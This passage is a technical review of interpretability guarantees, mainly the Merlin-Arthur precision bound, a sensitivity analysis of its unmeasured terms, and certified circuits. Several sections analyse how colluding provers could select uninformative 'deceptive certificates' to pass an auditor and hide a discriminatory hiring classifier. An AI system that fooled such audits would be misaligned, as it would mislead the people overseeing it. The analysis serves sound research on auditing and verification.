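Without the "Don't know" answer, Arthur would have to guess a class from an ambiguous piece. Abstaining counts as a failure when the piece came from Merlin but not when it came from Morgana, so an Arthur who always abstained would have perfect soundness and no completeness. Training balances the two goals, and Wäldchen and colleagues gave more than half the weight to resisting Morgana in their experiments.

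In a test on handwritten digits from one to five, Merlin and Arthur kept the error rate low without Morgana, even when Merlin could send very few pixels. The pixels themselves carried little information about the digit, but Merlin and Arthur used them as a code for it. With Morgana present, the error rate rose for small sets of pixels, and the pixels Merlin sent became informative.

Training three programs against one another can be unstable, but the guarantee does not require the training to succeed. Researchers can take any version of the three programs, measure its two scores on the test set, and apply the theorem.

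### Fish and fruit

Some codes still work despite Morgana because she can rarely exploit them. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of 14 pictures, seven in each class.

| | Six pictures | The seventh picture |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | One fish each, all different | All six fruits |
| Class 2 | One fruit each, all different | All six fish |

Merlin sends a fish for class 1 and a fruit for class 2. This works for 12 of the 14 pictures but fails for the seventh picture in each class, where he has only the wrong kind of thing to send. Those are also the only pictures Morgana can exploit. For example, she can send a fish from the picture with six fish, and Arthur will answer "class 1" when the picture belongs to class 2. Merlin fails and Morgana succeeds on one picture in seven, so completeness and soundness are both about 86%.

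However, each fish appears in exactly two pictures, one in each class, so knowing that a picture contains a particular fish predicts its class with a precision of 0.5, the same as a coin toss. The fish are informative only as a group, since six of the seven pictures with any fish belong to class 1. The group differs from the individual fish because all the fish in class 2 are in one picture.

κ measures this crowding. Take a class $l$ and a set of features $F$, and consider only the pictures that contain at least one feature from $F$. For a single feature $z$, compute

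$$\kappa_l(z,F)=\frac{\text{share of the other class's pictures that contain } z}{\text{share of class } l\text{'s pictures that contain } z}.$$

For a fish and class 1, the share is 1 in the other class, where the only picture with any fish has all of them, and 1/6 in class 1. The ratio is 6. The full definition is

$$\kappa=\max_{l}\;\max_{F}\;\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_{z\in F,\;z\subseteq y}\kappa_l(z,F)\Big],$$

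where $y$ is a random picture of class $l$ that contains something from $F$. In words, take the worst feature in each such picture, average over the pictures, and then find the set of features and the class that make this average largest. For the fish and fruit, κ is 6. It can never be below 1 if any feature appears in both classes, since a set containing only that feature gives a ratio of exactly 1.

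κ can also be enormous. In another of their examples, one class contains every picture with exactly half its pixels red, and the other contains an all-red picture. The all-red picture shares a feature with every picture in the first class. If each picture has just 20 pixels, κ is 184,756.

Changing the design of the game does not necessarily remove the problem. In another design, a selector sends one piece of the picture to a cooperative classifier and the rest to a hostile one, which tries to identify the class from it. The fish-and-fruit code also works in this design, except on the two crowded pictures.

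### The theorem, term by term

The guarantee combines five quantities:

- **Completeness error, ε_c.** The share of pictures for which Merlin fails to get the right answer from Arthur, in whichever class this share is larger.
- **Soundness error, ε_s.** The share of pictures for which Morgana gets a wrong class from Arthur, again in the worse class.
- **Class imbalance, B.** The size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller one.
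- **Relative success rate, α.** Morgana's success rate divided by Merlin's, counting only pictures that contain a feature with which Merlin convinces Arthur of the class in question. Morgana works on pictures from the other class and Merlin on pictures from that class. The theorem uses the lower of the two classes' values.
- **Asymmetric feature correlation, κ.** The crowding measure defined above.

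Theorem 2.11 of the paper states that

$$\text{precision}\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon_c-\frac{\kappa\,\varepsilon_s/\alpha}{1-\varepsilon_c+\kappa\,\varepsilon_s/(\alpha B)}.$$

The proof is easiest to follow with equal numbers of boats and islands. The boat features are those Merlin uses to convince Arthur of "boat". Merlin succeeds on at least a share 1 − ε_c of the boats, so at least that share of them contain a boat feature. Morgana could fool Arthur on any island that contains one, because he would accept that feature from her too. If she fooled him on every such island, at most a share ε_s of the islands could contain a boat feature. As a group, the boat features would then be at most ε_s/(1 − ε_c) times as common among islands as among boats.

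A real Morgana misses some islands that contain a boat feature. If α is 0.5, she succeeds half as often as Merlin, and twice as many islands may contain a boat feature as her successes suggest. Dividing ε_s by α corrects for this.

The argument so far treats boat features as a group, but precision concerns individual features, and the fish example shows how much the two can differ. By the definition of κ, the average feature's island-to-boat ratio is at most κ times the group's ratio. The odds that a picture containing such a feature is an island are therefore at most $t=\kappa\varepsilon_s/(\alpha(1-\varepsilon_c))$. Odds of $t$ are a probability of $t/(1+t)$, which is the fraction in the theorem when B = 1.

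The separate ε_c term accounts for the pictures on which Merlin fails. The proof contains no information about the features he sends for those pictures, so it sets their precision to zero. B is needed because the same feature frequencies imply different odds when one class has more pictures than the other. A larger B lowers the bound.

For the fish and fruit, κ = 6, both errors are 1/7, and α and B are both 1. The fraction is (6/7)/(12/7) = 1/2, so the bound is 1 − 1/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. The true precision is 0.5. The guarantee holds but is useless, because even uninformative features have a precision of 0.5 in a balanced dataset. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, both errors would fall to 1%, κ would rise to 99, and the bound would rise to 0.49, while the true precision would still be 0.5. Because the bound comes this close to the true precision, no general formula in these five quantities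 could be much tighter.

α can cause a similar failure even when Merlin and Arthur make no mistakes at all. In another constructed dataset, the pictures in one class have only a few non-zero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed total. Each of these pictures shares those pixels with a much fuller picture in the other class. Merlin simply sends all the non-zero pixels. To copy him, Morgana would have to find the few pixels in a full picture that add up to the right total. This is the subset sum problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method. She fails, α is tiny, and Arthur classifies everything correctly from uninformative features.

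Wäldchen and colleagues expect real data to be less troublesome than this, and recommend giving Morgana an algorithm at least as powerful as Merlin's. That may be difficult in one use they propose, where an outside auditor checks a company's hiring system. The company builds Merlin and the auditor builds Morgana, so the guarantee weakens if the company has much better algorithms or more computing power.

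### What the experiments tested

The researchers' first experiment also uses the hiring example. They trained Arthur on census records to predict a person's sex, imitating an employer who hires only men and wants to hide it. Merlin could show Arthur one column of each record, and the researchers penalised him for showing the "sex" column.

Without a soundness requirement, the penalty hid the discrimination, as a dishonest employer would want. Merlin stopped showing "sex" and instead showed "education" for men and "hours per week" for women. Arthur could get the answer from Merlin's choice of column and ignore the value in it. When the researchers required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to showing "sex" despite the penalty. When they made the penalty about three times as large, he hid "sex" again, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance, and the discrimination stopped.

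Standard explanation methods did much worse on the same task. For each of six popular methods, the researchers trained an ordinary network to predict sex while keeping the "sex" column out of its explanations. All six networks were more than 98% accurate, compared with 75% for a network without access to that column, yet none of the methods strongly highlighted it.

For that experiment, the researchers had removed "relationship" and "marital status", two columns that correlate strongly with sex. When they restored these columns, Merlin could hide "sex" under the larger penalty and still reach a completeness of 71%, mostly by showing "relationship". This agrees with the theorem, which guarantees only that the selected features are informative and does not address whether an employer may use them.

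The census results show that Morgana can break a simple code, but they are a weak test of the danger that κ represents, because a fish-and-fruit code needs many features packed into a few records. κ cannot exceed the number of features in a record, which is only about a dozen when Merlin shows one column at a time.

The second experiment, the handwritten-digit comparison mentioned earlier, used two pairs of digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. Small groups of pixels recur in this dataset, so the researchers could estimate precision by counting. For instance, 13 images contained the piece that Merlin selected from one picture of a 4, and all 13 were 4s. The bound was close to the measured precision when Merlin could send many pixels. For very small pieces the bound dropped sharply, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits, which raises ε_c because the theorem takes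 ε_c from the worse class.

The bound was also closest to the measured precision when Merlin and Morgana used the same method. It was too pessimistic when Merlin was a trained network and Morgana a search procedure, because Morgana could search each test picture directly while Merlin had to rely on what it had learned from the training pictures.

Wäldchen and colleagues treat these results as evidence that κ and α are harmless, and say that other datasets need testing. But this check requires features that recur often enough for researchers to count them, and in those cases they can measure precision directly and have less need of the theorem. They do need it for photographs, where the check is rarely possible.

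### An assumption in place of a measurement

Comparing the bound with the measurements required an assumption about the two unknown terms, κ and α. Assumption 2.12 is that both are "$\mathcal{O}(1)$", or of constant order, which means that they stay below some fixed limit as the problem grows, for example as pictures gain more pixels. That is too vague for a guarantee about a particular dataset, because any finite number is a constant. In the fish-and-fruit dataset κ is only 6, and the guarantee is already useless. The notation also sets only an upper limit on α, when the danger is that α is too small. In practice, the assumption has to mean that κ is close to 1 and that α is not much below 1.

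The authors acknowledge that they cannot confirm this for κ, and they write in an appendix that bounding κ is impossible for most real-world datasets. They conjecture that even if a dataset contains a set of features with a large κ, finding it "poses a computationally challenging task for Merlin". They also expect a learning barrier, because the code that Merlin and Arthur learn from training pictures has to work on test pictures too, and an intricate code built from a few unusual pictures probably wouldn't work on them.

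The proof makes the conjecture more plausible than the theorem suggests. κ is a maximum over all sets of features, but the proof applies it only to the features with which Merlin succeeds. If he never finds the fish-and-fruit code, the value for his own features may be small even when κ is very large. However, calculating that value requires knowing how often each of his features appears in each class, and anyone who knew that could calculate the precision directly.

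Wäldchen (2023) proved a version of the conjecture in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*. He assumes that Merlin and Arthur collude, as a company might to pass an audit, to find the least informative features that still keep completeness and soundness above set levels. This task is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm solves every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The proof turns a known hard problem into a deception problem. The known problem is to find the group of $k$ people in a network with the most friendships among them. Each friendship becomes a pair of pictures for which Merlin can send either an honest feature or an uninformative one, and each person becomes a picture from the other class. If Merlin uses the uninformative feature for a friendship, Morgana can fool Arthur on the pictures for both friends. When Morgana can fool Arthur on at most $k$ pictures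 under the soundness requirement, the best deception is to use the uninformative feature for every friendship within the group of $k$ people that has the most friendships.

Under a further conjecture about dense networks, no fast algorithm can always approximate the worst possible deception even to within a factor of about $m^{1/8}$, where $m$ is the number of available features. With a hundred million features, that factor is about 10.

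Wäldchen warns that his results "do not yet imply that deceptive certificate selection cannot happen". In the worst datasets, the features can be less precise than the scores suggest by a factor of order $m$, which is far larger than $m^{1/8}$. The proof also concerns only the hardest cases, and nobody has shown that deception is hard on typical photographs or hiring records. Training a classifier is NP-hard in the worst case too, yet engineers routinely train good ones. The result is a reason to think a large κ is less dangerous than it looks, but it does not give a value to put in the formula.

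### Later systems keep the assumption

The original game works poorly on large photographs, where Merlin has too many pixels to choose from and people find the selected pixels hard to interpret. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) moves the game from pixels to concepts. A pretrained model first turns the picture into a list of scores for concepts that people can name. Merlin and Morgana then select a few of these scores, and Arthur sees only those. For natural photographs, the system scores 10,000 words and phrases by how well each fits the picture, and the selectors pick 32.

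Using concepts instead of pixels raised completeness from 35% to 67% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and from 15% to 83% on CIFAR-100, which has small images in a hundred categories. On ImageNet, soundness was above 99% for both versions.

Turan and colleagues do not solve the problem of κ. They state that κ and α "cannot in general be estimated from data". They assume that κ is bounded, and they use the same kind of network for Merlin and Morgana, which they offer as informal evidence that α is close to 1. They do not calculate a precision bound for any dataset, and they describe the theory as a "theoretical lens" rather than a certificate.

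They do suggest that κ cannot exceed the number of active concepts in an input, which would make it fairly small. This appears to be a mistake, because the limit is the number of features in an input, and in their system a feature is the whole set of concepts that Merlin selects. There are more than $10^{92}$ ways to choose 32 concepts from 10,000. The distinction matters in the red-pixel example, where κ is 184,756 even though no picture has more than 20 red pixels.

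On ImageNet, the theorem would give no useful bound even if κ were 1. It handles only two classes, so Turan and colleagues apply it to one category at a time, such as "coffee mug" against everything else. With a thousand equally common categories, an uninformative feature has an average precision of 0.001² + 0.999², or about 0.998. The bound cannot exceed 1 − ε_c, which is 0.67 for a category with average completeness. The bound could be useful only if the completeness error were below about 0.2%.

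Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding Hallucinations*, apply the game to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Arthur is the language model, and Merlin and Morgana hide parts of the document to help or mislead it. Unlike Turan and colleagues, they do report a numerical guarantee. They express it as information instead of precision. When two classes are equally common, learning the class provides one bit of information, and features with precision $p$ provide at least

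$$1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average. If completeness and soundness are both 90%, they calculate a guaranteed 0.28 bits, which corresponds to a precision of 0.8. In their experiments, counting only the questions that the model answers correctly, they report at least 0.3 on every dataset.

Those figures come from a shorter version of the theorem:

$$\text{precision}\;\gtrsim\;1-\varepsilon_c-\frac{\varepsilon_s}{1-\varepsilon_c+\varepsilon_s}.$$

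Deiseroth and colleagues leave κ, α and B out of the formula and refer to an appendix for them. This amounts to setting all three to 1, the most favourable possible value for κ and B. For the six fish and six fruits, the shorter formula gives a lower bound of 0.71 on precision. With 99 of each, the bound rises to 0.98, but the true precision is still 0.5.

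## Varying the unmeasured term: a worked sensitivity analysis

Deiseroth and colleagues leave κ and α out of the formula, so they report the guarantee for almost the best possible case. A sensitivity analysis would also show the worse cases. Neither they, Wäldchen and colleagues, nor Turan and colleagues carry one out. The calculations below illustrate how one could work and are not published results. They assume two classes of equal size and use invented scores, with a completeness error of 5% and a soundness error of 1%.

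### One number for two unknowns

The estimand is the average precision of Merlin's features, and the conclusion to test is that it reaches some required level, such as 0.9. In the theorem, κ and α appear only as the ratio κ/α. A single sensitivity parameter, R = κ/α, can therefore represent both:

$$\text{precision}\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon_c-\frac{R\,\varepsilon_s}{1-\varepsilon_c+R\,\varepsilon_s/B}.$$

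The natural reference point is R = 1, where the features are equally crowded in both classes and Morgana does as well as Merlin.

If Morgana matches Merlin and all the boat features are equally common within each class, R is the average number of boat features in the islands that contain any, divided by the same average for the boats. R = 5 then means that these islands hold five times as many boat features, on average, as the boats do. For the six fish, the averages are 6 and 1.

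| R | Guaranteed average precision | Guaranteed information about the class | Share of explanations sure to have a precision of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.67 bits | 70% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits | 50% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.40 bits | 27% |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.23 bits | 0% |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.03 bits | 0% |

Between R = 1 and R = 10, the guaranteed precision drops by about a tenth, while the guaranteed information drops by about 40%.

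The last column matters to anyone who receives a single explanation, because a good average can hide some bad ones. Wäldchen and colleagues use the average to limit the share of bad explanations. At R = 5, the average feature falls short of perfect precision by at most 0.10, so at most half of the features can fall short by more than 0.20; otherwise the average shortfall would exceed 0.10. At R = 20, the average shortfall could exceed 0.20, so this rule no longer limits the share of features that fall short by more than 0.20.

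### The breakdown value

Let $t$ be the required precision, and write $c = 1-\varepsilon_c$. The margin $q = c - t$ is what remains for the fraction in the formula once the completeness error has taken its share. The conclusion breaks down when the fraction uses up the whole margin:

$$\frac{R\,\varepsilon_s}{c+R\,\varepsilon_s/B}=q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R^*=\frac{q\,c}{\varepsilon_s\,(1-q/B)}.$$

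For a required precision of 0.9, the margin is 0.05, and R* = (0.05 × 0.95)/(0.01 × 0.95) = 5. For 0.8, the margin is 0.15 and R* is about 17. Requirements above 0.94 fail even at R = 1.

These thresholds depend heavily on the two measured scores.

| Completeness error | Soundness error | R* for precision 0.9 | R* for precision 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 5 | 17 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 34 |
| 5% | 2% | 2.5 | 8 |
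| 2.5% | 1% | 8 | 21 |
| 10% | 1% | None | 10 |

R* is inversely proportional to the soundness error, so halving that error doubles the failure the guarantee can tolerate. The completeness error reduces the margin. At a required precision of 0.9, a completeness error of 10% leaves no margin, however small the soundness error is.

Class imbalance has little effect on R* here. If one class were nine times as large as the other, the breakdown value for 0.8 would fall only from about 17 to 14.5. But uninformative features would then have an average precision of 0.82, so a guarantee of 0.8 would not rule them out.

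The same calculation applies to the 0.28 bits that Deiseroth and colleagues report for a completeness and soundness of 90%. At R = 2, the guarantee falls by half, to 0.14 bits. At R = 6, which is the κ of the fish-and-fruit dataset, the guaranteed precision is 0.5 and the guaranteed information is zero.

### A weak search does the same damage as difficult data

The guaranteed precision is 0.85 when R = 10, whether that value comes from a difficult dataset searched by a capable Morgana (κ = 10, α = 1) or from an easy dataset and a Morgana who succeeds a tenth as often as Merlin (κ = 1, α = 0.1).

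With two unknowns, the breakdown value becomes a line. For a required precision of 0.9, the conclusion holds as long as κ is no more than 5α, so κ can be as high as 2.5 when α is 0.5 but must be 1 when α is 0.2. Economists call such a line a breakdown frontier. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) defines it as the set of parameter values at which the conclusion just fails, and uses one for before-and-after comparisons that rest on two doubtful assumptions.

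*Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) traces the breakdown point to Cornfield and colleagues and credits Horowitz and Manski (1995) with the first formal definition. It also notes that curves of equal results do not always separate the safe combinations from the unsafe ones. They do here because the precision bound only falls as κ grows or α shrinks.

A weak Morgana is easy to miss because she also lowers the measured soundness error. Suppose that 4% of islands contain a boat feature, that Merlin succeeds on every boat that contains one, and that κ is 1. A Morgana who always finds the feature produces a soundness error of 4%, with α = 1. A Morgana who finds it a quarter of the time produces an error of 1%, with α = 0.25. The ratio $\varepsilon_s/\alpha$ is 4% in both cases, so the theorem guarantees the same precision, 0.91. An analyst who measured the 1% error and assumed that α was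 1 would report a guarantee of 0.94.

Strengthening Morgana therefore does not loosen the bound as long as her extra successes come from features that Merlin also uses. If they come from features he never sends, the soundness error rises but α does not, and the bound becomes too pessimistic.

Giving both selectors the same method is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't establish the value of α. Deiseroth and colleagues say Merlin and Morgana have comparable strength because both score each word or sentence separately and then hide the highest-scoring ones. But the two look for features in different surroundings, and in the subset-sum example the same few pixels were easy to find in one class and nearly impossible to find in the other.

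### Dropping the assumption about κ

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ cannot exceed K, the largest number of features in any one input, so an analyst can use K as an upper limit without assuming anything about κ. In the counting picture, the limit holds because an island cannot contain more than K boat features, and a boat that contains any contains at least one.

How much this helps depends on what Merlin may send. A handwritten-digit image has 784 pixels, so a small cutout of fixed size and shape has at most 784 possible positions. With K = 784, α = 1 and the invented scores, the guaranteed precision is about 0.06. If Merlin may send any set of pixels, K is about $10^{236}$, and Wäldchen calls the limit "unusable" in such cases.

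The limit is a counterpart to Manski's no-assumption bounds, because it replaces the unknown degree of crowding with the worst crowding possible in a picture. In this example, the precision could be anywhere from 0.06 to 1.

The low end is a real possibility, not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose there are 784 kinds of fish. In class 1, 95% of the pictures contain one fish each, spread evenly over the kinds, and in class 2, 1% of the pictures contain all 784. Fruit follows the same pattern with the classes swapped. Merlin and Morgana would get exactly the invented scores. But each kind of fish would appear in 0.12% of class 1 pictures and 1% of class 2 pictures. Merlin would therefore be using fish to indicate class 1, even though a picture containing any given kind would belong to class 1 only about 11% of the time.

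Guarantees this low are also easy to convert to bits incorrectly. The formula is symmetrical around 0.5, so entering 0.06 gives 0.68 bits, slightly more than the guarantee at R = 1. The correct figure is zero, because a precision of at least 0.06 might be 0.5, in which case the features would carry no information.

Unlike the bounds for a treatment effect, this bound improves with better scores. With K = 784, guaranteeing a precision of 0.9 would require a soundness error below about 1 in 15,700. To be 95% confident that the error is this low for any one class, a researcher would need about 47,000 test pictures from that class, and Morgana would have to fail on all of them.

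Restricting Merlin is probably more practical. Suppose he must choose one of 16 fixed tiles that divide up the digit image. K is then 16, and Morgana can try every tile, which ensures that α is at least 1. With the same scores, the guaranteed precision would be 0.81, with no assumption needed about κ or α. In the terms of *Breakdown Analysis for Instrumental Variables with Binary Outcomes* (2025), the conclusion that precision is at least 0.8 holds even in the worst case, because its breakdown value of about 17 is higher than any value κ could take. However, a single tile may not show enough of the digit, which would lower completeness.

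The census experiment comes close to this design, with 11 columns per record and one column per explanation. With K = 11 and the invented scores, the guaranteed precision would be 0.85. But the researchers required a soundness of only 90%. With soundness at exactly 90%, even perfect completeness would guarantee a precision of 0.48, which is below the 0.5 of a coin toss.

Sending fewer concepts helps much less than one might expect. In one experiment by Turan and colleagues on CLEVR-Hans3, a synthetic dataset of simple objects, Merlin sends 12 of 64 concept entries, so K, the number of possible selections, is about 3.3 trillion. Sending only four lowers completeness just slightly, from 98.9% to 97.7%, but K is still 635,376.

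Another way to avoid κ is to change the estimand. Wäldchen and colleagues prove a separate theorem for a perfect Morgana, who finds a misleading piece whenever one exists. It excludes every picture on which Merlin fails or Morgana succeeds, which is at most 6% of them with the invented scores. On the rest, Merlin's features have a precision of exactly 1, whatever the value of κ. In the fish and fruit example, this leaves the 12 pictures with a single item. The theorem is hard to use because it leaves out the pictures that cause the problem, and nobody can tell whether a new picture would be excluded without knowing its class.

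### Adding the sampling error

So far the two error rates have been exact, but in practice they come from a finite test set. The analyst should replace each with an upper confidence limit before calculating anything else. Wäldchen and colleagues provide a formula for the margin to add to both. With $N$ test pictures in each class, it is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{sample}}=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\eta)}{2N}},$$

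where η is the accepted risk that at least one of the limits is wrong. The 4 is there because two kinds of error in two classes make four rates to estimate. With 10,000 pictures per class and η = 0.05, the margin is 0.015. That sounds small, but it raises the soundness error from 1% to 2.5%, and the breakdown value for a precision of 0.9 drops from 5 to 1.4.

Much of that drop comes from the formula, which has to cover every possible error rate and is loose for rare errors. Exact binomial limits are tighter. The table assumes observed errors of 5% and 1% in both classes, with 95% confidence in all four limits together.

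| Test pictures per class | Upper limit on completeness error | Upper limit on soundness error | R* for precision 0.9 | R* for precision 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 5.0% | 1.0% | 5.0 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 5.5% | 1.2% | 3.6 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 6.8% | 2.0% | 1.6 | 7 |

With 1,000 pictures per class, a reported breakdown value of 5 should be 1.6, which leaves very little room for either a crowded dataset or a weak Morgana.

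The limits also assume that the researchers chose the three programs before looking at the test data. In the census experiment, they saved a version after each of 20 rounds of training and reported the one with the highest completeness among those that were at least 90% sound. If they used the same records to choose that version and to certify it, the limits have to hold for all 20 versions at once, so the 4 in the formula becomes 80. For the census test set, which has 4,913 records in each class, this raises the margin from 0.021 to 0.027.

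A perfect score, such as the 100.00% soundness that Turan and colleagues report on CLEVR-Hans3, needs the same treatment. Entering a soundness error of zero removes R from the formula, so the guarantee appears not to depend on κ or α. But if Morgana failed on all of 1,000 pictures in each class, the true success rate could still be about 0.4%. With that rate and an observed completeness error of 5%, the breakdown value for a precision of 0.9 is about 7. A Morgana too weak to find anything would also have produced a perfect score, and no confidence limit can correct for that.

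## How much the examples may change before a circuit changes

With Merlin and Arthur's theorem, the analyst has to vary κ/α to find where a conclusion fails. Two newer guarantees, both for circuits, include such a limit as a radius, which is how far the examples can change before the guarantee no longer holds. *Certified Circuits* measures the radius by the number of examples added, removed or replaced. Hadad and colleagues measure it by the largest change to any pixel within each example.

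### Voting on each component

A circuit depends on the concept dataset that researchers use to find it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats the circuit like any other estimate from a sample, and measures how much it varies from one sample to the next. *Certified Circuits* responds to this instability with a procedure that can be wrapped around any discovery algorithm:

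1. Go through the concept dataset and delete each example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$.
2. Run the discovery algorithm on the remaining examples and note which components are in the circuit.
3. Repeat this many times (1,000 in the experiments) and calculate the share of runs that include each component.
4. Choose a threshold τ between 0.5 and 1. Certify a component as in the circuit if more than a share τ of runs include it, and as out if more than a share τ leave it out. Abstain on the rest.

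The final circuit contains only the components certified as in. Because 1,000 runs only estimate the true share, the researchers certify a component only if it passes a statistical test strict enough to give 99.9% confidence in all the decisions together. For image models, a thousand runs took only about 2.4 times as long as one, because the program scores each image once and reuses the scores.

The radius, meaning the number of edits that the certificate covers, is

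$$r=\Big\lfloor \log(1.5-\tau)\,\big/\,\log p_{\text{del}}\Big\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The formula comes from work on malicious software. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, wanted a detector that attackers could not fool by editing a few bytes of a program, so they deleted bytes at random and took a vote over many damaged copies.

Suppose someone replaces $r$ examples, and we compare the runs before and after using the same random deletions. A run can turn out differently only if it keeps at least one of the replaced examples. It deletes all of them with probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, so the replacements can affect at most a share $1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$ of the runs. The radius is the largest number of replacements for which a component that started above τ is sure to keep its majority.

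With τ = 0.99 and $p_{\text{del}}$ = 0.9, the formula gives log 0.51 / log 0.9 = 6.4, so the radius is 6.

| Examples changed | Runs that could be affected | Lowest possible share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.72 |
| 6 | 47% | 0.52 |
| 7 | 52% | 0.47 |

The table also shows a gap in the theorem. *Certified Circuits* states that within the radius the circuit "provably remains unchanged", but the proof covers only the majority vote. After six edits, a component might appear in just 52% of runs. It would still have a majority, but the procedure, if repeated, would abstain on it and drop it from the circuit.

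A single edit to the examples can change a circuit. Suppose the discovery algorithm leaves out a certain component whenever one odd photograph is in the data. Without the photograph, every run includes the component. If the photograph is added to the examples, one run in ten samples it and leaves out the component, so the component's share of the votes falls to 0.90, below the threshold of 0.99. The certificate does rule out a complete reversal, in which most runs leave out a component that the researchers had certified as part of the circuit.

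### A radius the analyst chooses

Unlike an E-value, the radius is not calculated from the data. The analyst sets it by choosing τ and $p_{\text{del}}$, and the data determine only how many components pass. The deletion rate matters most. Even with a unanimous vote, the radius cannot exceed log 0.5 / log $p_{\text{del}}$, which is 6.6 for a deletion rate of 0.9. A higher rate gives a larger radius but leaves fewer examples in each run.

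| Test | Examples | Average number kept per run | τ | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, one class of photographs | 50 | 20 | 0.95 | 1 |
| GPT-2 Small, sentences with two names | 100 | 5 | 0.90 | 9 |
| GPT-2 Small, spans of years, altered prompts | 100 | 1 | 0.95 | 59 |

A radius of 59 for a dataset of 100 prompts is less impressive than it sounds. If the deletions are independent, as the proof assumes, about 37% of the runs behind it keep no prompts. How the software handles an empty dataset then partly determines whether a component reaches 95% of the votes. The prompts also follow a template, so one prompt may be nearly as informative as a hundred.

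### What the tests found

For images, the researchers looked for circuits in ResNet-101, an image classifier, using 50 photographs from each of 100 ImageNet classes. The components were 3,840 channels, each of which detects some visual pattern. To score a circuit, they set every channel outside it to zero and counted how often the network still named the class correctly. They then tested the same circuits on four collections of shifted images.

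| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Unusual contexts, poses and weather | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Blurred photographs | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| Photographs chosen because they fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| Photographs chosen as anomalies | 81% | 93% | 98% |

The certified circuits were also 15% to 52% smaller. Their individual channels may explain why they did better. In the circuit for "digital watch", certification kept channels that respond to watch faces and dropped many that respond to hands and wrists.

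The paper's headline figure of "up to 56% higher accuracy" comes from the photographs that fool classifiers. It is a relative gain, from 60% to 94%, or 34 percentage points. It also depends on how the discovery algorithm scores channels. With two other scoring methods, accuracy on the same photographs rose from 20% to 36% and from 24% to 28%. On ViT-B/16, a classifier with a different architecture, certification changed the best accuracy by about two points at most. Every figure is the best result from a range of circuit sizes. The ImageNet row uses the same photographs to find and test the circuits.

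The accuracy measure is generous because the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100%. This may partly explain why a circuit can score 94% on photographs where the full model scores 7%. Those two scores also mean that the circuit and the model disagree on at least 87% of the photographs, so the circuit is not faithful to the model on them.

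The language tests used GPT-2 Small, where a circuit is a set of connections chosen from 32,491 candidates. The "up to 80% fewer components" result comes from prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1399 to the year", with a distracting clause added before the answer. The ordinary circuit used 4% of the connections and the certified one used 0.8%, and both were 100% accurate. On a harder task with two names and distracting text, the certified circuit was more accurate (91% versus 85%) but only 2% smaller. The researchers tried nine combinations of τ and $p_{\text{del}}$ and reported the best one for each task.

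They also checked whether the gains came only from averaging over many runs. On the image tests, they built a second circuit from every component that won more than half of the same 1,000 votes. It beat the ordinary circuit but fell well short of the certified one. The strict threshold therefore seems to improve accuracy, even though the proof covers only the majority vote.

### Proofs over a continuous region

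Hadad and colleagues certify that a circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full model's on every image in which no pixel differs from a sampled image by more than ε. Verification software normally checks a single network, so they build one that feeds the same input to the full model and to a copy of the circuit, with the components missing from the circuit fixed at zero. The software then compares the two outputs over the whole region around each sampled image. To find a small circuit, they start with the whole network and try removing one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the software can still prove that the outputs stay within the tolerance.

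Fixing the missing components at zero is somewhat arbitrary, because the model may never produce those values in normal use. A second guarantee instead covers any values that the full model would give the missing components for some input in a region, while the circuit's own input stays fixed. The combined network has two inputs, one for the circuit and one for the full model that supplies the missing values.

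The experiments used four small image networks with 8 to 72 components. The researchers derived each circuit from three test images on which the model performed well. For comparison, they found ordinary circuits by checking agreement on the three images alone, then used the verifier to check whether those circuits also held throughout the region.

| Task | Ordinary circuits that held | Average size, ordinary | Average size, proved | Average time to find a proved circuit |
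|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits held every time because the search accepts only circuits that do. The failure rate of the ordinary circuits is more informative because the changes are so small. At the CIFAR-10 setting, an altered picture of a bird looks almost identical to the original.

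Ordinary circuits were also fragile under the second guarantee. Those found by setting the missing components to zero held in 38% to 58% of cases, and those found by setting them to their average values held in 33% to 63%. These percentages exclude checks that timed out, which made up 31% of the checks on CIFAR-10.

Proofs of this kind are still limited to small models, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes in a review of the field. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) applies the idea to small transformers, the architecture behind language models, and checks whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a simple written program on every input in a declared set. For GPT-2 Small, Asiaee (2026) uses statistics instead of proof in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. His method gives a confidence interval for a circuit's fidelity under a chosen distribution of interventions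 on the model, and shows how much the result depends on that choice.

### Reading the two radii as breakdown values

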